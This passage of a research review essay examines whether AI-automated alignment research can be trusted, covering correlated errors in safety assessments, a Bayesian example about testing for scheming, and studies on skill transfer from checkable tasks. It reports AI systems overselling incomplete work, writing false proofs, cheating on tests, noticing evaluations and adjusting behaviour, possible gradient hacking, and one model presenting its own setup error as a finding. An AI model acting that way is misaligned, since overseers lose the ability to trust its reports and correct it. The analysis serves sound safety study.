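4. Other sciences correct such errors over time. Alignment researchers may not get the chance, because an error might come to light only after a misaligned model is in use.
5. An assessment could therefore pass every review, report a low risk and be badly wrong.

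Most of the argument depends on step 2, for which the evidence is indirect. The aether shows that a whole field can be wrong, but physicists eventually ran the experiments that corrected the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues contrast physics with psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test and errors last longer. They cite the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of researchers that repeated published psychology experiments and reported in 2015 that many of the results could not be reproduced. Bowkis and colleagues think researchers might be unable to tell whether most alignment research at a given moment is right or wrong.

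These cases make shared error plausible, but they don't show how often people misjudge evidence about AI models. The safety researchers in the *TASTE* experiment often disagreed about proposals, but that disagreement is noise in their judgments, and the argument depends on mistakes that researchers share.

The problem also grows as agents take over more of the judging. In the early stages, people choose the research directions and put the assessment together, sometimes informally, as in the paper's example of a survey of research staff in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. Later, agents would invent new concepts and draft the assessments, and people would be more like a funder reading reports from its grantees.

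Agents would also begin to design the metrics. A flawed metric can do more harm than a flawed paper, because every project that optimises against it inherits the flaw. In the weak-to-strong experiment, people chose the metric and the agents only tried to raise it.

### Why AI-made errors may be harder to catch

Human researchers make undetected errors too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect more such errors in research done by AI, and the evidence for these reasons varies a great deal.

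The most important reason is that training on human feedback rewards research that looks correct to reviewers, so it tends to remove the errors they notice and leave the ones they don't. Suppose agents make 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors but only 10% of the subtle ones. They catch 50 errors and miss 50. If training then reduces each kind of error by the percentage that reviewers catch, 5 obvious errors and 45 subtle ones remain, of which reviewers catch 9 and miss 41.

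The research has improved, but reviewers who used to find half of the errors now find fewer than a fifth. The number of undetected errors has fallen by only 18%, yet if reviewers judge the research by how many errors they find, they will think it has become more than five times as reliable.

In this example, selection makes reviewers overconfident without increasing the number of errors they miss. For that number to rise, training would have to teach agents new ways to seem right, such as describing a weak result in confident language. There is some evidence that this happens. Bowkis and colleagues cite reports of AI systems that oversold incomplete work, wrote convincing but false proofs and cheated on tests. They say such behaviour appears to get worse on harder tasks, but accept that many of these errors are still fairly easy to catch.

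Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. In the paper's hypothetical example, an agent saves a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, where the model under test could see the name and realise it was being tested. A reviewer who spotted this could fix it in seconds, but other leaks would be harder to find. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models can recognise their own writing, so a model might be able to tell from the style of a test that an AI wrote it. This finding supports the proposed mechanism, but it is still a prediction that such leaks will spoil many experiments. Some unfamiliar mistakes may also be easier to catch because they look odd.

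Another reason is that copies of a model share weights and training data, so they may also share mistakes. Ten human teams might have different training and favour different methods, while ten copies of one model might all misread a result in the same way. How much this matters is unknown, because human researchers also read the same papers and use the same benchmarks, and Bowkis and colleagues do not measure whose errors are more alike.

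The volume of AI research may also overwhelm reviewers. On this point the paper cites a 2012 review from a medical informatics journal on automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated advice. A closer example has since come from mathematics. Four days after OpenAI's October release, nobody had yet confirmed its Lean statements. Mathematicians could take as long as they needed, but an AI company waiting to release a model might be in more of a hurry.

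The final reason is that people may be unable to follow the arguments at all. A method for aligning a superintelligence could rely on concepts that people don't have, or on patterns that a model has picked up from vast amounts of data. Bowkis and colleagues offer this only as a prediction and give no example from current research. The Riemann hypothesis proof is also too long for anyone to read, but Lean could check it, whereas no such checker exists for an argument that a model is honest.

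There is good evidence that AI research contains errors and that some of them are persuasive. The claim that reviewers will miss more errors in it than in human research is still a forecast. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment to help test it. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team, with help from AI, would try to find them. This would show which errors get past which kinds of review, although planted errors may differ from the ones that training leaves behind.

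### Ten studies that share an assumption

An assessment can be wrong even if every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving evidence that a new model is not scheming. If they all rely on the same false theory of how AI systems behave, all ten may be misleading. Their paper gives no figures, but an invented example shows how large the effect can be.

Suppose developers start by thinking that there is a 20% chance that the model is scheming. They run ten studies. A safe model passes each study with probability 0.9, and a scheming model passes with probability 0.45, so a pass is twice as likely if the model is safe. The model passes all ten. If the studies are independent, Bayes' rule gives the odds that it is scheming:

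(0.2 / 0.8) × (0.45 / 0.9)¹⁰ = 0.25 / 1,024 ≈ 0.00024

The probability of scheming has fallen from 20% to about 0.024%, or roughly 1 in 4,100.

Now suppose that all ten studies assume that a scheming model will behave differently from a safe one in short conversations. There is a 10% chance that this is false, in which case a scheming model also passes each study with probability 0.9. The odds become

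0.25 × [0.9 × (0.45 / 0.9)¹⁰ + 0.1 × (0.9 / 0.9)¹⁰] ≈ 0.25 × (0.0009 + 0.1) ≈ 0.025

The probability of scheming is now about 2.5%, a hundred times higher than before. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the assumption is false.

More studies of the same kind would barely help. Five passes leave the probability of scheming at about 3.1%, ten leave it at 2.5%, and no number of passes can bring it below about 2.4%. Testing the assumption itself would be much more useful. If a single experiment cut the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 1%, the probability after ten passes would be about 0.27%.

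Developers get almost no warning from the results, because a safe model would often pass all ten studies, and ten passes raise the chance that the assumption is false only from 10% to about 12%. Developers who treat the studies as independent will therefore see consistent results and report a risk a hundred times too low.

Real studies can depend on one another in more complicated ways. A shared technique for examining a model's internals is easier to notice than a flawed reward model that trained the agents who wrote both papers, or a blind spot that the reviewers share. A group of studies can even be linked when no two of them are, and comparing papers in pairs would miss this. For example, if someone tosses two fair coins and records each result and whether they match, any two of these three facts are independent, but together they determine the third.

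The links can also change suddenly. Some researchers worry that a capable model could learn to interfere with its own training, which they call gradient hacking. Studies that assumed a model could not do this would all become unreliable as soon as one could.

Basing the assessment on a few important papers would simplify the problem, but if an agent chooses the papers, people have to trust its judgement. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a variation in which an agent runs a few new studies designed to capture the findings of a larger body of research. Developers would score these studies by how well another agent could use them to predict the original conclusions. People would have less to read, but a mistake that ran through the original research could carry over into the new studies, and the score would not reveal it.

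Engineers who write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, sometimes draw a network showing how their pieces of evidence depend on each other. They can then calculate a combined probability that accounts for these dependencies, but only the ones someone has thought to include. Debate and similar oversight methods mostly assume that the parts of an argument are easy to recombine, so they do not yet solve this problem either.

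### Why alignment may lack safe feedback

Griffin argues in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* that alignment researchers may be unable to rely on mistakes surfacing later, because the most direct feedback is often the most dangerous. For example, giving a new drug to patients shows whether it works in people, but a bad drug may kill them. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe, but the results may not hold in people.

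Capabilities researchers can usually test a training method on a small model first. If it fails, they lose time and money but can start again. The decisive test of whether a superintelligence is aligned is to deploy it, and if it is misaligned, people may no longer be able to correct it. Safer tests exist, such as asking human evaluators whether alignment research looks good, but optimising for their approval could produce errors that they find convincing.

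Griffin's claim is only about feedback. Automating capabilities research might also be very dangerous, since it could produce a misaligned system, but developers could easily tell whether capabilities had improved. A reader of Carlsmith's essay makes the same comparison on a larger scale. People could judge the success of capabilities research by revenue, and eventually by the world's output of chips and electricity, but they would still have to judge alignment for themselves. The reader suspects that capabilities research may be easier to automate, no matter how hard people work on automating alignment research.

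If so, the order of events becomes important. According to Griffin, what matters is whether researchers have solved alignment for a given level of capability by the time models reach it. Automated alignment research could make steady progress and still produce a solution too late.

John Wentworth raises a related worry in *The Case Against AI Control Research*. As Griffin summarises it, an early but powerful AI produces alignment research that looks good, and developers cannot safely check whether it is good, because that would mean building a superintelligence. Safeguards against a disobedient AI would not prevent this failure, because the AI has done what its developers asked and they cannot tell that the research is wrong.

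One of Griffin's readers considered dividing the checking, with a leading mathematician vouching for the mathematics and engineers for the design, but "wouldn't bet the world on it". Even if every expert were right about their own part, someone would still have to judge whether the parts together showed that the system was safe, and there might be no one who understood all of them.

Wentworth's scenario depends on no safer test exposing the mistake. If the flawed method also failed on a model only slightly more capable than today's, developers could discover the problem in time to fix it.

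### How far the replies go

Some people reply that human science has the same faults. One of Griffin's readers points out that people also struggle to do alignment research without a measurable goal. This is a fair objection to the claim that AI research will be worse, because nobody has shown that it will contain more undetected errors, and in the example of the 100 errors it contained slightly fewer. But this is no reason to trust a safety assessment. If both human and AI researchers would probably misjudge a model, we should conclude that neither can yet show that it is safe.

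Human science also has some protection that a large group of identical agents might lack. A reader of Bowkis and colleagues' paper objected that it treats research as engineering and leaves out luck, adaptation to new problems and ideas from outside the field. An outsider is more likely to question an assumption that everyone else shares. Developers could try to imitate this by using models from several companies and involving people with different views, though models trained on much the same text might still agree for the same bad reasons.

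Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that results in other sciences, and in capabilities research itself, are also hard to evaluate. This difficulty could slow the development of dangerous models, and it gives companies a strong commercial reason to find better ways of evaluating AI work. But he thinks mistakes in those areas may matter less, so methods that are good enough for them may not be good enough for alignment. He also thinks AI might transform the other sciences only after AI research has accelerated, when much of the time for alignment research has gone.

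Another reply is that capabilities may grow gradually. If each model is only a little more capable than the last, a mistaken assessment might cause a small, visible failure long before it could cause a catastrophe. One of Griffin's readers says that AI progress has been rapid but very continuous, with smaller gaps between models because companies release them more often. Griffin agrees that much depends on whether this continues.

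The reply also depends on how quickly people can find and fix mistakes. If that takes three months, a change spread over five years allows twenty rounds of correction, while the same change in six months allows two. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and formerly led alignment research at OpenAI, thinks the change could be very fast. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he writes that six months of fully automated AI research could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the transformer was introduced. He is very uncertain about when full automation will happen, and says it could take from several months to several years.

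By November Christiano sounded more urgent. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports on lectures in Toronto in which he described AI going from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability in just a few months. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He also said that current risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to detect emerging problems and respond properly. So even if errors did appear in weaker models, developers might not act on them in time.

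These are one expert's forecasts, and others, such as Ege Erdil, expect slower change. Much of Christiano's argument also predates the current evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that Christiano might have described much the same situation in 2016, apart from the timing. METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before is some evidence of acceleration, but it falls well short of showing that a decade of progress could happen in six months.

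Gradual progress might not be enough even if it continues. A weak model that has nothing to gain from misbehaving may act well whether or not it is aligned, so an error in assessing it would cause no visible failure until a later model did have something to gain. Geoffrey Irving, one of Bowkis's co-authors, told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026 that he expects a "phase shift" as models pass human intelligence. If people lose the ability to judge models' work at about that point, a method with a good record on every earlier model could fail when people are least able to notice. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* adds that people are already not very good at catching errors in models' work, and that early successes could make them complacent.

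A further reply is that researchers can measure alignment failures in current models. Bowkis and colleagues largely agree, saying that misalignment is often easy to catch today because models tend to state their intentions in their written reasoning or act in obviously deceptive ways. Researchers can therefore test whether a training method reduces deception in a current model, which is real progress.

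Combining many such measurements into an overall judgement is harder. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current language models pretty well aligned, though he is very worried about future ones. A Redwood Research essay published about five months later argues that current models seem pretty misaligned. The two may be giving weight to different behaviour, since a model can have decent values and still exaggerate what it has finished. But if experts can disagree this much about models they use every day, an overall judgement of a more capable model will be harder still.

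Measurements may also become less reliable as models improve. Gibbs reports Christiano's warning that AI systems can notice when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. Christiano also argues that training agents to maximise reward might lead them to cover their tracks, and says recent incidents suggest the danger is more than theoretical. His concern goes beyond the argument of Bowkis and colleagues, which assumes that no AI is trying to deceive anyone. If one is, the errors in an assessment may be ones it chose because people will miss them.

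Being able to measure today's failures is thus most useful for the near future. According to Patel's summary of the interview, Christiano thinks fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. But he does not give any single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find a solution during an intelligence explosion, a period in which they rapidly improve their own successors. Developers would then have to judge that solution when models were changing fastest and there was the least time to check it.

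## Whether training on checkable tasks improves uncheckable ones

If people will miss many of the errors in AI-made alignment research, skill transfer from checkable tasks would help a great deal, because a model's research judgement could improve without anyone having to score it. Researchers have tested for this kind of transfer on tasks that are easier to judge than research.

### One model, several kinds of training

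In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained several copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters that had not yet been trained as an assistant. Each copy received the same amount of reinforcement learning, with the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts each. The copies differed only in the choice of prompts and the source of the reward.

Some copies were trained on competition mathematics and others on questions from the web, mostly about science. A third set of prompts contained ordinary chat requests, such as a teacher asking for help with a science project or a traveller looking for cheap hotels in Hong Kong. For mathematics and web questions, the reward came from either an automatic check of the final answer or a reward model, which scored the whole response without access to the correct answer. Chat requests have no correct answer, so their reward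 always came from the reward model.

MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, measured mathematical ability. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measured the quality of open-ended answers. On both, another language model compares each answer with one from a version of GPT-4, and the score reflects how often the tested model wins. The AlpacaEval score also corrects for length, because such judges tend to favour long answers.

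| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, automatic check | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat requests, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics problems with checked answers clearly improved the model's open-ended writing, even though it earned rewards only for correct final results. But the improvement levelled off early. After five passes through the problems, the model scored 27.2 on AlpacaEval, and ten more passes added less than three points. Over the same ten passes, the copy trained on chat rose from 42.4 to 61.2. More checked data doesn't seem to help either. An existing model of the same size, which other researchers had trained with a checker on 46 times as many questions, taken from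 the web, scored 30.3.

Replacing the checker with the reward model added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval with mathematics prompts, compared with 12.7 points with web questions. Yin and colleagues suggest that the choice of reward matters more when answers to a prompt can differ in more than their final result.

The pattern held across variations of the experiment. In a model with 8 billion parameters, training on checked mathematics raised the AlpacaEval score from 14.2 to 35.6, while chat training raised it to 63.6. A different judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave much lower scores but ranked the copies in the same order. When Arena-Hard scores were corrected for length and formatting, the chat-trained copy still scored higher than the one trained on checked mathematics, 77.0 to 62.8.

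Skills also carried over from chat to mathematics. Training on chat prompts, such as requests for hotel recommendations and lesson plans, improved the model's mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. This weakens the evidence that mathematics training builds general habits of reasoning. Both kinds of training may mainly have made the model more reliable at mathematics it could already do, as short runs of reinforcement learning often seem to.

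### Better reasoning or better manners?

Some of the improvement in open-ended answers may also come from learning the basic form of an answer. A base model continues text, and it often keeps going after it has answered the question. On Arena-Hard, about 26% of the base model's answers ran up to the length limit, compared with about 3% after training on checked mathematics. A judge would prefer the answers that stopped, even if the thinking behind them was no better.

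One way to separate the two effects is to start from a model already trained to behave as an assistant. Yin and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on such a model, Meta's small Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Training on checked mathematics raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8 to 23.3, and its Arena-Hard score from 26.0 to 27.2. Chat training with the reward model raised them to 35.1 and 45.9.

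This suggests that learning to answer properly explains a large part of the original gain, but the evidence isn't conclusive. Checked training did little for Llama's mathematics either, raising its MATH500 score from 43.6 to 46.8, so there was little improvement to carry over. Like Llama, a frontier model can already answer properly, but companies can improve its mathematics far more.

These results may not apply to alignment research, partly because the models had only a few billion parameters. A much larger model might form general habits over longer training that these models did not. The experiment also covered only single answers without extended reasoning, whereas a research project can involve days of planning and revision.

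The tasks also differ in how reliably people can judge the results. Most people can tell a useful hotel recommendation from a useless one, so developers can train a good reward model on their preferences. The most successful training in the experiment therefore depended on reliable human judges, who are not available for hard-to-supervise tasks such as the hardest parts of alignment research.

The chat-trained copies also had an advantage on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard because the reward model and the judge both score answers by how good they look to a reader. These copies had therefore practised something close to what the benchmarks measure, which explains part of their lead over the mathematics-trained copies. Neither benchmark tests whether a model would choose a sound experiment over one that only looks sound.

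Combining the two kinds of training worked fairly well, though the order mattered. A copy of the model trained on checked mathematics and then on chat scored 83.2 on MATH500 and 80.3 on Arena-Hard, both higher than with either kind of training alone. When mathematics came second, the AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2, while Arena-Hard hardly changed. Further training on checked mathematics can apparently undo some of the quality gained from training with a reward model, at least by one measure.

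### From mathematics to other subjects

Researchers have also looked for skill transfer by testing whether models trained on mathematics get better at other subjects. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning. Many had improved greatly at mathematics without improving elsewhere.

To compare them, the researchers defined a transferability index. For each benchmark they calculated the relative gain,

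(trained score − base score) / base score

and averaged these gains within each group of benchmarks. The index is

transferability index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tasks) / (average relative gain on mathematics)

If a model's mathematics scores rise by an average of 50% and its scores on other tasks by 20%, the index is 40. A negative index means the model improved at mathematics but got worse at the other tasks.

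Models trained with reinforcement learning consistently had a higher index than those trained with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked solutions. But these models also differed in their training data and design, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same set of mathematics problems. Some copies learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model, and another was rewarded for correct answers in its own attempts.

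They tested every copy on four mathematics benchmarks, four benchmarks of other reasoning, and four that need little reasoning. The last four cover answering questions about a passage of text, common sense about time, following instructions, and spotting made-up information.

| Training on mathematics | Average on mathematics | Average on tasks needing little reasoning | Index for those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
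| None (base model) | 27.7 | 45.7 | – |
| Imitating solutions with long reasoning | 49.8 | 21.1 | −41.2 |
| Imitating solutions without long reasoning | 32.3 | 29.0 | −250.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 53.2 | +29.3 |

Both forms of imitation weakened the model's other abilities, while reinforcement learning slightly improved them. The same was true of programming. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, from 29.7 to 40.6, while imitating long reasoning lowered it to 21.9. In Yin and colleagues' smaller experiment, a copy of the base model trained to imitate worked mathematics solutions also scored lower than the original on MATH500.

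The index divides by the gain in mathematics, so a small gain makes a loss in other abilities look larger. The copy that imitated shorter solutions improved only a little at mathematics and therefore has by far the worst index, even though it kept more of its other abilities than the copy that imitated long ones.

Relative gains also give great weight to benchmarks on which the base model did badly. Reinforcement learning raised the reading comprehension score from 10.0 to 28.2, a relative gain of 182%, while the other three benchmarks in the group rose by 1%, 9% and 14%. Without reading comprehension, the index would fall from 29.3 to about 4.6, which is still positive but more consistent with the model keeping its other abilities than improving them.

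Huan and colleagues explain the difference by how much each method changes the model. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on its own attempts, so training mostly adjusts things it already does. Imitation pushes it towards another model's way of writing, even on tasks unrelated to mathematics. Their measurements of the models' outputs support this, because reinforcement learning changed word probabilities much less than imitation did. The evidence from the models' internal activity is weaker. On tasks needing little reasoning, this activity shifted by nearly the same amount under reinforcement learning (36.9 units) as under imitation of long reasoning (38.2), yet the model trained by reinforcement learning improved on those tasks while the one trained by imitation lost more than half its average score.

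These results are mildly encouraging for skill transfer, since developers also use reinforcement learning to train models on mathematics and code with automatic checks. The experiment shows that skills can transfer between subjects, and a model that gets better at coding or following instructions may well be a better research assistant. But every task in the comparison has a correct answer, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model would be better at deciding what to research.

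### Frontier models on work that needs judgement

The most capable models have had far more training on mathematics and code than any model in these experiments. If such training also produces good judgement, they should already show some. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested this at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The group gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It graded the results by the standards it applies to its employees.

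In October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues warn that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, because the criteria they met may be the easier ones. For instance, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. They generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement.

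A mistake by GPT-6 Astra shows how this could matter for alignment research. In a pilot experiment, it set the answer length limit too low for the models it was evaluating, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A safety team that made the same mistake might conclude that a model was incapable of something dangerous, when the model had run out of room to answer.

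Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met Epoch's employee standard on any task. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference is a particular problem for any plan in which models filter their own ideas, since it could lead them to discard the best ones.

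Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% in that round, 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two models are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Benchmarks consist largely of checkable tasks, so if skill transfers reliably, the index should predict performance on real work fairly well. The gap could be partly due to chance, because the round had so few tasks. It could also mean that some other part of training has a large effect on judgement.

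METR has studied tasks even closer to alignment research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), its November report on public models, covers abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems. Its researchers scored these evaluations and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

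Meanwhile, models kept improving quickly at checkable work. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the length of the tasks frontier models can complete, measured by how long they take people, is doubling about every 3.6 months. Faisal adds that METR's report included few judgement tasks, which makes it hard to predict how quickly models will improve on them.

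The gap may not be due only to checkability, because the tasks also differ in other ways. OpenAI's models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original set, which is easier as well as more checkable. Ramez Naam, an author and investor whom Faisal cites, used company data to estimate how long a real task can be for a model to succeed 80% of the time. He got about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, while extrapolating from METR's chart gave figures 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Real tasks often depend on unfamiliar code, missing context and colleagues' unstated expectations, all of which can make a model fail even when the result is easy to check.

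OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, examines this unevenness in the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, gives some of the figures. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and 79% of jobs checking on training runs, but they failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. Programmers can test such software, so a lack of checking can't fully explain the failures. In September, OpenAI had said that its staff still set research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

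An improvement in a frontier model's judgement does not show which training caused it, because companies train these models on human preferences as well as on checked answers and seldom publish the mixture. METR's assessment of Anthropic does not settle the question, since its estimate concerns well-specified tasks. The weak results count against the idea that large amounts of training on checked answers automatically produce expert judgement, but they are compatible with slower transfer that has not yet produced work good enough to use.

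### Progress that nobody would notice

Models can improve steadily at a task for years while their output remains useless. A researcher who asks each new model to propose an experiment, and rejects every proposal, may wrongly conclude that models aren't improving.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose an experiment has to meet 14 requirements, and a model meets each one independently with probability p. The probability that the experiment is fully correct is then p¹⁴.

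| Chance of meeting each requirement | Average number met | Chance of meeting all 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.0 | 0.006% |
| 80% | 11.2 | 4% |
| 90% | 12.6 | 23% |
| 95% | 13.3 | 49% |
| 99% | 13.9 | 87% |

Meeting 80% of an experiment's requirements instead of 50% is a large improvement, but someone who wants a correct experiment would hardly notice it. An increase from 90% to 99% adds little more than one requirement on average, yet it turns a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

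One safety researcher looked for this pattern by asking 12 models, released over about three years, to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper by Irving, Christiano and Amodei. The paper proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI. In the experiment, a small neural network acts as judge and must identify a handwritten digit from only six of the image's pixels. Two players take turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. Both choose their pixels by searching through possible moves. A correct reproduction needs a working version of the game and a judge trained on sparse pixels.

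The researcher wrote a list of 14 requirements and let each model try three times. GPT-3 quickly strayed from the task. GPT-3.5 could define a network for recognising digits but made basic errors in the rest. GPT-4 Turbo often left the difficult parts as empty placeholders. The programs by GPT-4.1 and o3 looked mostly correct but contained subtle mistakes, such as a missing minus sign on the liar's turns that made the two players cooperate when they should have competed. From GPT-5 onwards, most attempts succeeded, and all three of GPT-5.6's did.

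Pass/fail grading of the reproduction would have shown almost nothing but failure until GPT-5, then sudden success, even though the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. The researcher also argues that the task would have looked unsuitable for reinforcement learning in 2023, because all the attempts were so bad that a checker could hardly have distinguished between them. Once models could produce partly correct programs, the same 14 requirements could separate better attempts from worse ones. Some tasks may seem uncheckable today only because current models are bad at them.

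That is a good reason not to treat METR's result as a sign of stagnation. METR's researchers found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but they rated the work of the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Epoch's verdict also stayed the same, but Claude's average rose from 65% to 82% between the October and November rounds, assuming that the two are comparable, while OpenAI's best model stayed at 65%.

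Epoch's method also leaves out some successes. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and it now partly automates that step. If a test drops each task once a model can do it, only tasks that no model can do will remain. The finding that no model met the standard on any task is therefore less discouraging than it sounds.

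However, the debate experiment is weaker evidence about research judgement than about coding. A correct version of the experiment already existed, so the researcher could list what a good attempt needed. Later models may also have seen more discussions or copies of the original experiment during training. A team designing a test of whether next year's model is honest has no complete list of requirements. It can list obvious ones, such as a control group, and track whether models meet more of them, but the most important requirement may be one nobody has thought of. Models could then keep improving on the listed requirements for years without producing a valid test.

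People could also use the argument to explain away any disappointing result. A steady run of useless output is as consistent with no progress as with hidden progress. Only partial scores can distinguish the two, and they require judges who can tell when one failed attempt is better than another. METR and Epoch have such judges for much of their work. On a hard-to-supervise task, though, a rising score could mean that models are getting better at the task or better at convincing the judges.

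### An experiment that would settle it

A company could test whether training on checkable tasks improves research judgement by making several copies of a strong model that already follows instructions. One copy would get no more training. Others would get increasing amounts of reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, with rewards only from automatic checks. Another would be trained on chat requests with a reward model, using the same amount of computing, to show whether any extra training has the same effect. None of the copies would get feedback on research.

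The test would need research problems whose answers the experimenters know but the copies do not. For example, the experimenters could train a hundred small models, half of them to lie in particular circumstances. Each copy would design tests to identify the models that lie, using a few of the hundred for practice. The experimenters would run the tests on the rest and count how many they classified correctly. Designing a good test takes judgement, but the score would not depend on whether anyone found the design convincing.

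Experts could also rate the designs before seeing the results, without knowing which copy wrote each one. If the designs they rated highest were the ones that worked, expert approval would be a reasonable substitute for the missing check on similar problems. If training raised the designs' ratings but not their accuracy, that would be direct evidence of the convincing errors that Bowkis and colleagues fear.

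People will often do research together with a model, so the experiment could measure that as well. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Anyone can check that result by timing the script. The experiment could use the same design to randomly assign participants different copies of the model to help them design honesty tests, then score the tests by how well they detect the known liars.

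Detecting a small effect would require many designs. If the untrained copy's designs worked 60% of the time and the trained copy's 65%, the experimenters would need about 1,500 independent designs from each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For an improvement from 60% to 80%, they would need about 80 from each. They would also need to test the designs on several kinds of lying, because a copy might find a trick that catches only one kind. Even then, a model that researchers taught to lie might be easier to catch than one that learned to lie during ordinary training.

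The most informative result would be how the accuracy of the copies' designs changes with the amount of checked training. If accuracy kept rising, and chat training did not have the same effect, developers would have good reason to expect further progress in mathematics and code to help with this part of alignment research. If accuracy levelled off early, as the AlpacaEval scores did after five passes, developers would have to train research judgement more directly, using whatever checks they could devise.

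## Partial substitutes for a checker

Developers who want to train research judgement directly need a way to score it. Several methods can produce a score where no exact check exists, but each relies on an outside source of knowledge, such as a worked solution, a published paper or a human judge. That source largely determines which alignment tasks the method can be used for.

### Verifiers that learn from worked solutions

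A model can criticise its own solution and revise it over many rounds, but the scores it gives its own work tend to rise while its accuracy stays flat. Wu and Raghunathan train a better critic by using the fact that mistakes are easier to find with a correct solution at hand.

Suppose a problem asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 5, and an attempt adds 50 and 20 to get 70. A model reading the attempt might miss the error. If it also has a worked solution that ends with 50 + 20 − 10 = 60, it can easily identify that the attempt counted the multiples of 10 twice.

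In self-trained verification, one copy of the model, the teacher, is given both an attempt at a problem and the worked solution. Another copy, the student, is given only the attempt. Training moves the student's written criticism towards what the teacher would have written, and also rewards the student for judging correctly whether the answer is right. After training, the student criticises new attempts without the worked solutions.

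Wu and Raghunathan tested this on science questions that a model with 8 billion parameters had failed in every earlier attempt. New attempts succeeded 1.5% of the time. Revising with an untrained critic raised this to 2.1%, and revising with the trained critic to 21.0%. A model about 30 times larger scored 8.0% without revision. On hard mathematics problems, a trained critic half the size of the model it was checking did almost as well as a full-sized one.

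This critic was used in the mathematics work described earlier, where practice at revising raised a model's unaided first-attempt success on hard problems by 30% in relative terms. The worked solutions contributed little to this gain. Across both sets of mathematics problems, first-attempt success rose from 23.7% to 31.2% with the trained critic, and to 29.8% when the model criticised itself during the same practice. The trained critic made more difference when revision continued after training, with 43.3% correct after 20 rounds, compared with 39.4% with self-criticism.

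The method needs worked solutions for training the critic and correct final answers for rewarding the model. An alignment team could supply both for mistakes it has already found. For example, it could take the code that wrongly discarded badly formatted answers from an honesty test, pair it with the corrected version, and train a critic to flag that kind of step. The team has no such pair for a flaw nobody has noticed. Wu and Raghunathan leave open whether the method extends to code and open-ended reasoning.

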